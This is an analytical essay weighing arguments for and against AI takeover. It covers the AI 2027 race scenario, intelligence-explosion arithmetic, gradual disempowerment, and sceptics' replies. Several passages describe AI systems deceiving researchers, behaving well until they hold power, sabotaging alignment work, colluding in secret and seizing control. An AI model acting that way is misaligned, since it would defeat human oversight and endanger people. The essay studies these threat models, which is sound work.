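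The figures are reasonably consistent. If only a superintelligence could take over, the chance of a takeover within a year can't be more than 1 in 3 on the current path, so the coin flip has to cover a longer period or a faster path. It is more puzzling that his one-year estimate more than doubled in two months. He told Patel that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) lists this among the things that changed his mind. That is a sensible reason to update, but an estimate that moves so far so quickly is not very stable, and Christiano had already warned that his September numbers were subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who gives such figures is "really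 just making a wild guess".

Other forecasters disagree about the same step. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated him on Patel's podcast, puts it at about 20%. They agreed that the gap makes little practical difference, since even a 20% chance would call for a serious plan.

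### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published a much longer scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In the "race" ending, one of two, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which think about 50 times as fast as people. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a committee of executives and officials narrowly votes to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only months behind.

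Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 is charming, useful and nearly always right, and the government comes to depend on it. The United States and China build huge numbers of robots and weapons because they fear each other. Their AI systems secretly reach a deal, which the systems present to their governments as a peace treaty. In 2030, when the robots can run the economy without people, the AI systems kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

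This story involves little fighting. The AI systems gain most of their power because people give it to them, and intelligence matters mainly because it makes them persuasive and useful. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this is only one of many routes, and that a superintelligence would probably find a faster one.

A scenario like this can show that a takeover is coherent, with no obviously impossible step. It also gives critics something definite to attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that it leaves out the defences people would build over the same years. The scenario can't show that a takeover is likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Vivid detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as written.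 But a low probability for this story doesn't imply a low probability of takeover, because other stories can end the same way.

The argument for takeover by superior intelligence depends on the part of the forecast that Kokotajlo once found too uncertain to publish. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had meant an earlier scenario to run past 2026, but when he reached 2027 and the automation of research took off, there was "so much uncertainty" that he deleted the last chapter. *AI 2027* is in effect that chapter, written four years later.

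### Would the gap open quickly?

Bostrom, Christiano and *AI 2027* all need AI research to speed up once AI does it. Some simple arithmetic shows when that would happen. Suppose that doubling the quality of AI software also doubles the amount of research the AI systems do each day, and that the first doubling takes six months. Later doublings will probably be harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Then:

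time for the next doubling = time for the last one × (growth in work needed ÷ 2)

If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.5, then about 3.4, and progress keeps accelerating until it hits some other limit. If each needs 2.5 times as much, they take 6 months, then 7.5, then about 9.4, and progress slows down. The threshold is a factor of two, and nobody knows which side of it AI research is on. Christiano calls the evidence "very uncertain" but thinks it suggests that the feedback might be strong enough for progress to accelerate.

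The arithmetic also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. That is doubtful if they share the same chips, because AI researchers learn by running experiments, which take computing power. One way around this is to choose better experiments, a skill known in the field as *research taste*. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post, quotes *AI 2027*'s claim that progress would run into "sharply diminishing returns" without experiment selection above the human range.

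That part of the forecast can now be tested. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on eight AI research tasks that the models could not have seen in training. Each model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code, so that a model couldn't score well just by being a good programmer. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same budgets. With a budget of 40 hours of chip time, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the experts. Models' efficiency with computing power doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every three months since.

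At first sight this is just what *AI 2027* needs. But Jaffe and Sherburn see a large gap between their tasks and AI research at the frontier. The models made their gains by tuning and adjusting known methods, and not through new ideas. The tasks were also small enough for a single chip, had answers that were easy to check, and came ready-made, whereas much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding which problem to work on. (In the models' favour, the best agent cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.)

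Other tests of judgment give mixed results too. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent papers, and a separate system tried to run them all. Three AI judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. When the models ranked their own proposals, their top choice was not clearly better than the first one they had written. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves.

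People who work with AI are getting faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make training software run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But this was one engineering task, and people still did part of the work.

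I expect AI this good at tuning known methods to speed up research a good deal, and it might start the feedback loop, since a lot of past progress in AI has come from tuning. It seems less likely to deliver a decade of progress in six months, because that decade included new ideas as well as refinements, and the models' gains on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks came from refinements. The mathematical results are the best reason to think this reliance on refinements won't last. They show that AI can have new ideas when it can check them easily, but checking an idea in AI research usually means running an expensive experiment. A fast intelligence explosion therefore looks possible but far from established, and the tests fit Erdil's 20% at least as well as Kokotajlo's 50%.

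### "It would find a way"

When asked how a superintelligence would beat an army, people often answer that it would find a way. Critics object that this claim can't be disproved. If someone shows how to block one plan, a believer can always reply that the AI would think of another, and that any human who could name the winning plan would be as clever as the AI.

When asked exactly how an AI would defeat humans, Yudkowsky usually replies with an example from chess. If you play Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, I can't tell you which moves it will make, because I would have to be as good as Stockfish to know. I can still tell you that you will lose. Someone can be confident about how a contest will end without knowing the steps that lead there, so it is unfair to demand that they list those steps.

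The reply answers the demand, but it doesn't show that humans would lose. We know Stockfish beats people because programs like it have done so repeatedly, and there is no such record for superintelligences against governments. Chess also starts with equal forces. An ordinary club player with enough extra pieces will beat even Stockfish, and humans would begin a struggle with AI holding the armies, the power stations and the chips. In some games, extra intelligence stops helping past a certain point. A bright child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat them. Chess players also can't add pieces or change the rules partway through a game, while people and AI systems could both do something like that.

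Given these limits, it is more useful to ask how large a handicap a given advantage in intelligence can overcome than whether the smarter side wins. Researchers can test parts of this by giving AI systems fewer resources than their human opponents and seeing who wins, and there are already results of this kind in hacking and persuasion. Such tests can't settle what an AI far more intelligent than us would do with everything at stake. But the claim that a superintelligence would find a way to win would be weaker if AI systems kept losing under modest handicaps as they grew more capable, and stronger if they kept overcoming larger ones.

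## The case that AI would take over without trying

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control to AI for good without a struggle. Companies, governments and audiences would keep choosing AI over people for ordinary reasons such as price and speed, until people had little effect on what happened. The arguments from numbers and from superior intelligence, by contrast, both involve AI systems trying to take control while people try to stop them.

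### Where the idea came from

Christiano now warns mainly about superintelligence, but his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* described a slower failure. Trial and error, he noted, only works on goals we can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If it wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would be good for the country, it has no similar way to measure success. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expected it to make us much better at persuading Bob than at informing him.

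For a while, pursuing the measurable goals would also advance the real ones. Police forces would reduce complaints by reducing crime. But hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining also lowers the number, and AI systems good enough at lowering it would end up doing that. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was changing the world. Christiano thought there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a time, and any country that slowed down would fall behind. He called this "going out with a whimper". The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on the other half of the essay, "going out with a bang", which is about AI systems that seek influence and behave well until a crisis leaves people unable to recover.

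Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worked on failures that have no single culprit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which he wrote with David Krueger in 2020, treated unemployment caused by automation as a slippery slope towards extinction. (Krueger later co-wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit.) In 2021, Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* told several versions of a story about a "production web". In the story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and the most automated companies can make deals fastest. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other, until they no longer need anything from anyone else.

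In one version the managers lose their jobs first, and in another the engineers do. In a third, regulators demand better reports, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Every version ends the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest carry on, and it hardly matters who is in front. He thinks competition similarly keeps an economy on course, so fixing or shutting down one AI system or company wouldn't be enough to change its direction.

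*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the production web under "diffusion of responsibility". Its real-life example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, without anyone intending it. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards. The production web story ends much worse, with humans running short of farmland, water and oxygen, but gradual disempowerment could happen without such shortages.

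### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large institutions serve people as well as they do. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't function without people. A government that lets its population go hungry and uneducated will be short of taxpayers, soldiers and engineers, even if nobody can vote it out. The argument then goes roughly like this:

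1. Explicit controls, together with the need for people, keep institutions more or less in line with what people want.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, including paid work, decision-making, art and companionship.
3. Competition pushes companies and countries to use the substitute.
4. Institutions lose their practical reason to serve people, and the explicit controls weaken too.
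5. Losses in one part of society speed up losses in the others, until people can't reverse them.

The fourth step is less obvious than it looks, because AI doesn't abolish elections. But elections work only if the losers step down, and they do so partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers could otherwise refuse to cooperate. A government that no longer needs those people's cooperation has less reason to step down when it loses.

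The argument requires AI good enough to replace people nearly everywhere. It doesn't require any AI system to want power, or the systems to plot together. AI doesn't have to improve suddenly either, because ordinary progress, year after year, would be enough. *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique, points out that accounts of this kind tend to assume uninterrupted technological progress.

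### The economy, the state and culture

In the economy, people have influence as workers and as customers. Workers can quit, strike or refuse to do something they think is wrong, and customers decide which products succeed. If AI did the work, workers would have nothing to withhold. People who lived on wages would also have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to care what they liked. This argument depends on human work losing most of its value, which economists dispute.

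A state needs people to pay for it and to carry out its orders. Some oil-rich governments already depend little on their citizens' taxes, and a government that lived off AI-run industries might not need them much either. Soldiers can also refuse orders. The 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building, whereas an army of obedient machines would do as it was told.

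*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests how elections could continue but come to mean little. Once AI systems can recommend a decision in moments, human deliberation looks too slow, so officials cut it back. They then lose the expertise they would need to challenge the recommendations, which makes further delegation look sensible. In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they have safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. Those numbers come from the model's assumptions rather than data from any actual government, so they are less believable than the mechanism.

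Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. People have always made culture and passed it on, so ideas that stopped their followers from working or having children tended to die out. AI systems that write and spread stories and songs wouldn't have that limit, so ideas that were bad for people could thrive. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is otherwise sceptical, calls this a great point but doubts that it would be enough. He argues that even if AI made most of the culture, people with money would still largely determine which culture was in demand. People harmed by AI entertainment would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

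That seems a good answer to crude addiction, but a weaker one to a slow change in what people admire, because people learn from their culture what a good life is. Someone who grew up with AI companions might not see a life without human friends as a bad one.

### How the losses speed each other up

If AI-run companies paid most of a government's taxes, the government would have a reason to relax a rule requiring a human to sign off on the companies' decisions. As the companies grew, they would fund more of the news and entertainment, which would tend to make human sign-off seem outdated and irrational. Fewer voters would then object when the companies asked for the next exemption. Each change would be small and would make the next one easier.

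The same links could also protect people. If most people kept their wealth, they could pay for culture they liked and support politicians who looked after them, and those politicians could protect their wealth. Kulveit and colleagues are surely right that economic power affects politics and culture, and that both affect the economy in turn. But it follows only that the three will tend to move together. They would move against people only if something pushed them that way, which in this argument is AI replacing human labour. If a society shared out the proceeds early on, the links might work in its favour.

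### A firm that hands over its decisions

A hypothetical furniture company has $100 million in annual sales and $95 million in costs, including $50 million for materials. AI agents that negotiate with thousands of suppliers at once could buy those materials 4% cheaper, saving $2 million. The managers hesitate to use them, but rivals adopt them and use the savings to cut prices by 2%. The company has to match those prices to keep its customers, so its sales fall to $98 million and its profit falls from $5 million to $3 million. It then adopts the same software, and its profit returns to $5 million. Customers now pay less and the owners earn as much as before, but AI does all the purchasing that people used to do.

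Next, the company lets an AI system decide whom to hire, because the purchasing system has better records than any recruiter of which employees help deals along and which slow them down. The AI system often chooses more software instead of a person.

The company hands strategy to its AI last. At first the directors study every major proposal. But the rivals' AI systems can spot an opportunity and close the deal in an afternoon, and a board that meets once a month keeps missing out. If the AI makes 200 serious proposals a month and the directors have time for ten, they must either turn down most of them or approve 95% unread. They start to review only the largest, and eventually they just set a profit target and read the annual results.

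Every step made sense for the owners, but the company has had losses that its accounts don't show. It no longer has the buyer who would have refused to deal with a dangerous factory, the clerk who would have called a journalist, or anyone who knows how to run the business without AI. If the company alone went back to human buyers, it would lose $2 million a year, or 40% of its profit. A law could make all the furniture companies go back together, but foreign rivals might then undercut them. In Critch and Russell's production web story, the failure comes at this point, where people can't agree when or how much to slow down.

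The handover to AI could be fast even without a coup, so "gradual" is a slightly misleading name for it. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and AI, firms may reduce their human share little by little, or a whole industry may switch to AI-only production when that becomes cheaper. Unemployment in the model can also rise slowly for a while and then jump.

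### Three things "taking over" could mean

If what happened to the furniture maker happened to every company, some people would say AI had taken over just by taking part in the economy. They could mean three different things, only one of which is a takeover.

People who argue that AI would take over without trying might mean that AI systems would decide where most of the money and materials went. That could happen without anyone losing control. Fund managers already direct trillions of dollars of other people's savings, and the savers can move their money if they don't like the results.

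Or they might mean that people depend on AI's decisions so much that it would be disastrous to stop using it. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. This dependence is dangerous because it takes away the option of switching AI off. But people can still control something they depend on. For example, governments decide where to build power stations, even though we depend on the electricity grid.

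The strongest meaning is that institutions stop responding to people. Citizens still vote and shareholders still pass resolutions, but their choices no longer affect what happens. This is the meaning that can amount to a takeover, but only if presidents and company owners have lost their say too. If the AI systems still obey a few hundred of them, power has become concentrated in those few people.

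Job titles don't show whether people still control an AI or have lost power to it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. The monarchy is a poor precedent for losing power without noticing, though, because Parliament fought a civil war against one king and executed him. A better check than titles is to ask for something unwelcome. For example, the directors of a furniture company run by an AI could order it to close a profitable factory and see whether the factory closes.

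In the example as it stands, the factory would close. AI directs the company's resources and the company depends on it, but the owners still receive their profits and can spend them as they like. For this to become a takeover, the AI systems must drift away from what the owners want, or the owners' money must stop buying them influence. Christiano's manipulative advisers are one way this could happen. Otherwise, the example ends with rich owners and a great many people without jobs.

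### Where critics part with the argument

The first premise, that institutions are roughly in line with what people want, is open to doubt. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 forum essay, objects that the framework depends on institutions being aligned with people well enough for feedback to correct mistakes, and that if they aren't, everything built on that premise needs to be reconsidered. If companies and governments already serve most people badly, people have less to lose to AI, but they also have fewer working controls to stop it.

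Another doubt is whether institutions look after people only because they need them. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too ill to work, who contribute little to production, which is evidence that institutions can serve people they don't need. But those people have children, friends and future pensioners on their side who do work and pay tax, and we have no example of a society in which hardly anyone was needed.

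In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of the story either involve misaligned AI (AI that pursues something other than what its developers or users want) or leave a small group of people in power. He reckons that dozens of people control the few countries and companies that lead in AI. If alignment were solved, those people could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and the group would be small enough to strike a deal. He guesses that a world in which alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

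He also doubts that AI could go on failing people for years without either being fixed or trying to grab power. In that time, millions of fast AI systems would be working on alignment, and they might well fix the problem. They might not if they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, but then the danger would be AI that seeks power after all.

Davidson then tried to build a version that would survive his own criticism. It has about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. The products flatter people a little and play down long-term risks, because that sells. People who insist on truthful AI use less of it and found fewer companies, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. Everyone else adopts beliefs that justify what they are doing. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected. The large number of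 competitors seems to be the reason, since a deal that a dozen leaders could reach might be impossible for hundreds of firms and their customers.

Critics also expect people to notice a slow loss of control, and Davidson thinks it would give us time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help. But noticing a problem early doesn't help if those who profit from it can block the remedy. People have understood for decades what burning fossil fuels does to the climate, and Critch and Russell use the fossil fuel industry as their example of something humans built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate.

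Matthew Barnett, who argued with Kokotajlo about the conquistadors, accepts that humans might lose influence but questions whether that would be so bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that the aristocracy lost relative power because of the Industrial Revolution, and that people don't generally think this was bad. This is a fair challenge to calling a loss of influence a "catastrophe". But the aristocrats lost power to other humans, under laws that still protected them. People who had lost all influence over their institutions couldn't count on the same protection.

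### Kulveit's replies

Kulveit found that many readers answered a different question from the one he asked, and he described the patterns in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. The most important is the "shell game". When he explains how people could lose economic power, readers reply that the state will redistribute the money. When he explains why the state might stop caring about people, they say that democratic culture will prevent it. When he says that culture could drift too, they suggest an economic or political fix. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but each relies on a part of society that AI is weakening at the same time.

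The chance that the economy, the state and culture all fail people depends heavily on whether their failures share a cause. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or about 3%. If a single cause makes them fail together, it could be as high as 30%. People who study only one of the three may be assuming the smaller number. The reply doesn't show that the larger number is right, but it puts the burden on critics to say which part of society would keep serving people while the others failed.

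Kulveit's "flinch" is the habit of returning to a more familiar danger, such as AI that seeks power, or of treating the argument as a retelling of Christiano's. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit argues that economists have their own version, often assuming that AI will change some of the numbers in their models but not the structure of society.

Some readers would leave the whole problem to future AI, on the grounds that it will either be aligned and solve it or be misaligned and doom us anyway. Kulveit replies that we should ask whom that AI would be aligned to. A powerful company or government will probably have built it, and by then weaker AI systems will already have changed what that institution needs from people. It is unlikely to be a faithful personal representative that you run yourself. This is also his best answer to Davidson, because an AI system can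 do what an institution wants without doing what any particular person wants. It does not explain why the institution's leaders would accept that.

One reader of the follow-up post disputed Kulveit's diagnosis, telling him that he was overcomplicating things and that most people just hear a short summary and think he is wrong. Another asked him for a detailed story of how the abstract argument would play out, as Critch and Russell had attempted. If someone says that the state will handle it, this reader suggested, Kulveit could work out what the state might look like in five years. Writing such a story would be a good test of the argument, and the hardest part would be showing how the last few powerful people lose control of AI systems that still do as they are told.

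## The case that humans would stay in charge

Many people who doubt that AI will take over still expect it to become very capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Some people in the most sceptical camp expect AI to do nearly all the work in the economy, but think humans will still own the capital and buy the products. They argue that however good AI gets, people will decide where to use it and what it may act on, and will have other AI systems to help them.

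### Intelligence is not power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of this view. It was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as our distant ancestors but vastly more power, because we have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we should worry about how much power people give AI, not how intelligent it is.

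Narayanan and Kapoor see two steps in the feared takeover. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and then they escape control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that powerful AI will be well-intentioned. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they want to stop capability from turning into power. Their methods come mostly from older kinds of engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system that crosses a set limit, and designers can make important actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon start approving them without checking.

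They also expect institutions to hand over power slowly, because AI has to prove itself in each new setting. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been copying the doctors' diagnoses. Even technologies that work can take a long time to raise productivity. Electricity had little measurable effect for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

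This slowness gives people a chance to catch bad systems early. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

That would weed out reckless systems, but an AI that behaved well until it had real power would pass every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to check it. They may be right, but then people would be safe because they could detect deception, and slow adoption would only give them time to do it.

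Slow adoption also protects AI companies less than it protects hospitals. AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers, so a system that wanted power could start there. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, that their argument about slow effects on jobs does not carry over to misuse, because a human attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt anything. An AI attacker wouldn't need to either. They rely on resilience against attacks, which means strengthening the likely targets, and Buterin also puts his hopes in defence. Kapoor and Narayanan leave military AI out of their analysis, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study, but this is a serious gap in any argument about who would end up in control.

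The question for gradual disempowerment is whether people would still be in control after AI had slowly spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They think market forces will drive this, because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. In self-driving cars, for example, Waymo was cautious and did well, while less careful rivals closed or sold up. But they admit that the market did not work this way for social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product. A slow loss of human influence would be even harder to trace to one.

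*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), gives the most direct reply. It forecasts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be so capable that today's judgments about what AI can't do will no longer apply. Narayanan now makes an exception for roughly this case. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He added in a Substack note that it is good for AI research to depend on slow humans because this keeps people in control, and that they could lose control if the loop fully closed. He thinks regulators should focus on that loop.

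With that exception, the argument gives strong reasons to expect people to keep control for as long as they stay involved in building AI and deciding where to use it. It is much less reassuring about a company that takes people out of the process to move faster.

### Planning in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AI would have only a small advantage over people if it tried to win by planning further ahead. They expected AI to surpass people in many technical fields, but doubted that it would be much better at strategy over years, because the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much.

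Weather is their model for this. Tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is no better than the average for the season. If errors grow at a steady rate, then:

extra days of useful forecast = days for an error to double × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

If a forecast's errors double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate let a forecaster see about 6.6 days further ahead, and measurements a thousand times as accurate add about 20 days. Each extra week requires roughly another tenfold improvement. Barak and Edelman think that business and politics are similar, and that a very clever planner would soon do no better than someone with a few good rules of thumb.

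They cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence. The chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and mayors about 0.6. Doctors scored higher, at 1.2, but earned about a third as much as the executives. They argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

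Barak and Edelman also think a long-term AI planner would face people who had AI engineers, analysts and security experts working for them on short, checkable tasks. People usually imagine it facing humanity as it is now, they say. They compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI staff with one run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the all-AI company would have much of an advantage. They say a takeover requires several key fields in which only AI systems with long-term goals are powerful.

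The point about forecasting seems right, and the history of weather prediction fits it. Better satellites, models and computers have extended useful forecasts by about a day per decade, which is valuable but small compared with the enormous increase in computing power.

But a side can win without seeing far ahead. A casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it makes money because it has a small edge on every bet. Suppose two sides meet in a series of separate contests, such as negotiations or attempts to break into a network, and one side has a 55% chance of winning each. That side has about an 82% chance of winning most of 100 contests, and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,000. An AI that was slightly better in the short term could therefore win overall without a long-term plan, provided it survived its losses and people didn't change the rules.

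Barak and Edelman can answer that people with short-term AI would match it in each contest, but that depends on whether the human helps the team or slows it down. They say in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would add nothing. Running a country depends much less on calculation than chess does, so people should remain useful there for longer. Barak and Edelman also doubt that a board would follow an AI's strategy blindly, but a board could end up doing so without choosing to, as the furniture company's directors did.

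The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI could take over by foreseeing everything, as if playing chess against the whole world, but much less reason to doubt that it could do so by adapting faster than its opponents.

### Companies and states already outclass us

Companies are also more capable than any one person, and they haven't taken over. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace rewrites the standard argument that AI threatens our existence with "corporation" in place of "AI". Companies pursue goals, such as revenue, that differ from what is good for people. They can do things no individual could, and they seek power. By the same reasoning they should end up controlling the future, yet we generally treat them as a problem that people can manage. Grace thinks anyone who makes the argument about AI must therefore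 say what makes AI different.

She also disputes the idea that humans rule the Earth because each of us is clever. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the American's power comes from other people, living and dead. The project to build the atomic bomb took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. So an AI twice as clever as any human would not have technology twice as good. If it were paid, it might be able to buy a larger share of the same technology, but its earnings would probably go to its owners.

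*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, objects that companies are the wrong comparison, because the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments are a less comforting precedent, since they have killed millions of their own citizens and a nuclear war between two of them could wreck civilisation. No state has conquered the world, largely because other states of similar strength stood in the way. Companies have a mixed record too. The East India Company conquered much of India with a private army that grew to about 200,000 men, and ruled there until the British government took over in 1858.

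Organisations are also made of people, which limits what they can do. Employees leak documents, refuse orders and leave for rival firms, and a company can't make a million copies of its best engineer. Grace lists being made of people among the possible reasons companies haven't destroyed us. An organisation made of AI systems would lack these limits, so we can learn little about how it would behave from the good behaviour of companies.

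Grace is still right that greater ability doesn't by itself lead to control, and that people who expect AI to take over have to explain what would make AI different. They can answer that AI systems can be copied, work quickly and don't need human staff, but this supports their case only if the copies work together. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

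### People would resist a slow loss of control

Those three arguments are mainly about AI that tries to seize power. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises two gradual scenarios. One is Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, and the other is a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption build up until society collapses.

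Jedlička mainly objects that the feedback in both accounts runs only one way, with each loss making the next more likely. Real societies also have feedback that works like a thermostat, where a change provokes a reaction against it. He thinks both accounts leave out several sources of this feedback.

People organise when they think a technology threatens them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

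Countries also govern AI differently. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both the technology and what people say about it. The "global and permanent" loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen under all of these systems.

The last source is psychological. People who feel that something is taking away their freedom often fight to get it back, which psychologists call reactance. But people can also grow attached to AI. In one study that Jedlička cites, children took only days to form strong bonds with robots that couldn't speak. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or relationships depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost out because of it.

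Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's expectations about AI become strong enough to change how it develops. (A technological singularity is a runaway leap in AI itself.) A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. A widespread fear of losing control of AI could have the opposite effect, by leading people to prevent that loss.

The best reply is that resistance needs bargaining power. The screenwriters had power because studios needed scripts, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which nobody needs the strikers' work. The machine-breakers lost even though employers still needed workers, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. People could resist effectively while they still did most of the work, but they might not be alarmed enough to do so until later. Differences between countries would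 help only if the cautious ones could keep up with the others. The AI-loyalists might speed up the loss of control, since they would have money, votes and a reason to defend the systems they depended on.

Jedlička shows that a smooth, unopposed slide into disempowerment is unlikely, but he neither shows nor claims that people would win. He accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that AI systems could attempt a takeover whatever the public thought. The replacement of human labour is a mechanism for gradual disempowerment, and whether the forces against it are strong enough remains an open question. Jedlička does not estimate their strength.

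### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

The sceptics' predictions that we can now check have held up well on how slowly society changes, but less well on how fast AI improves.

Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast of slow economic effects has held up so far. In May 2026, they cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Software is a harder test of the forecast because AI has advanced so far there. Narayanan reports that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. These companies release software only moderately faster than before, and it's unclear whether their users are better off. He expects the same in other office jobs, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the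 hard-to-define work in between.

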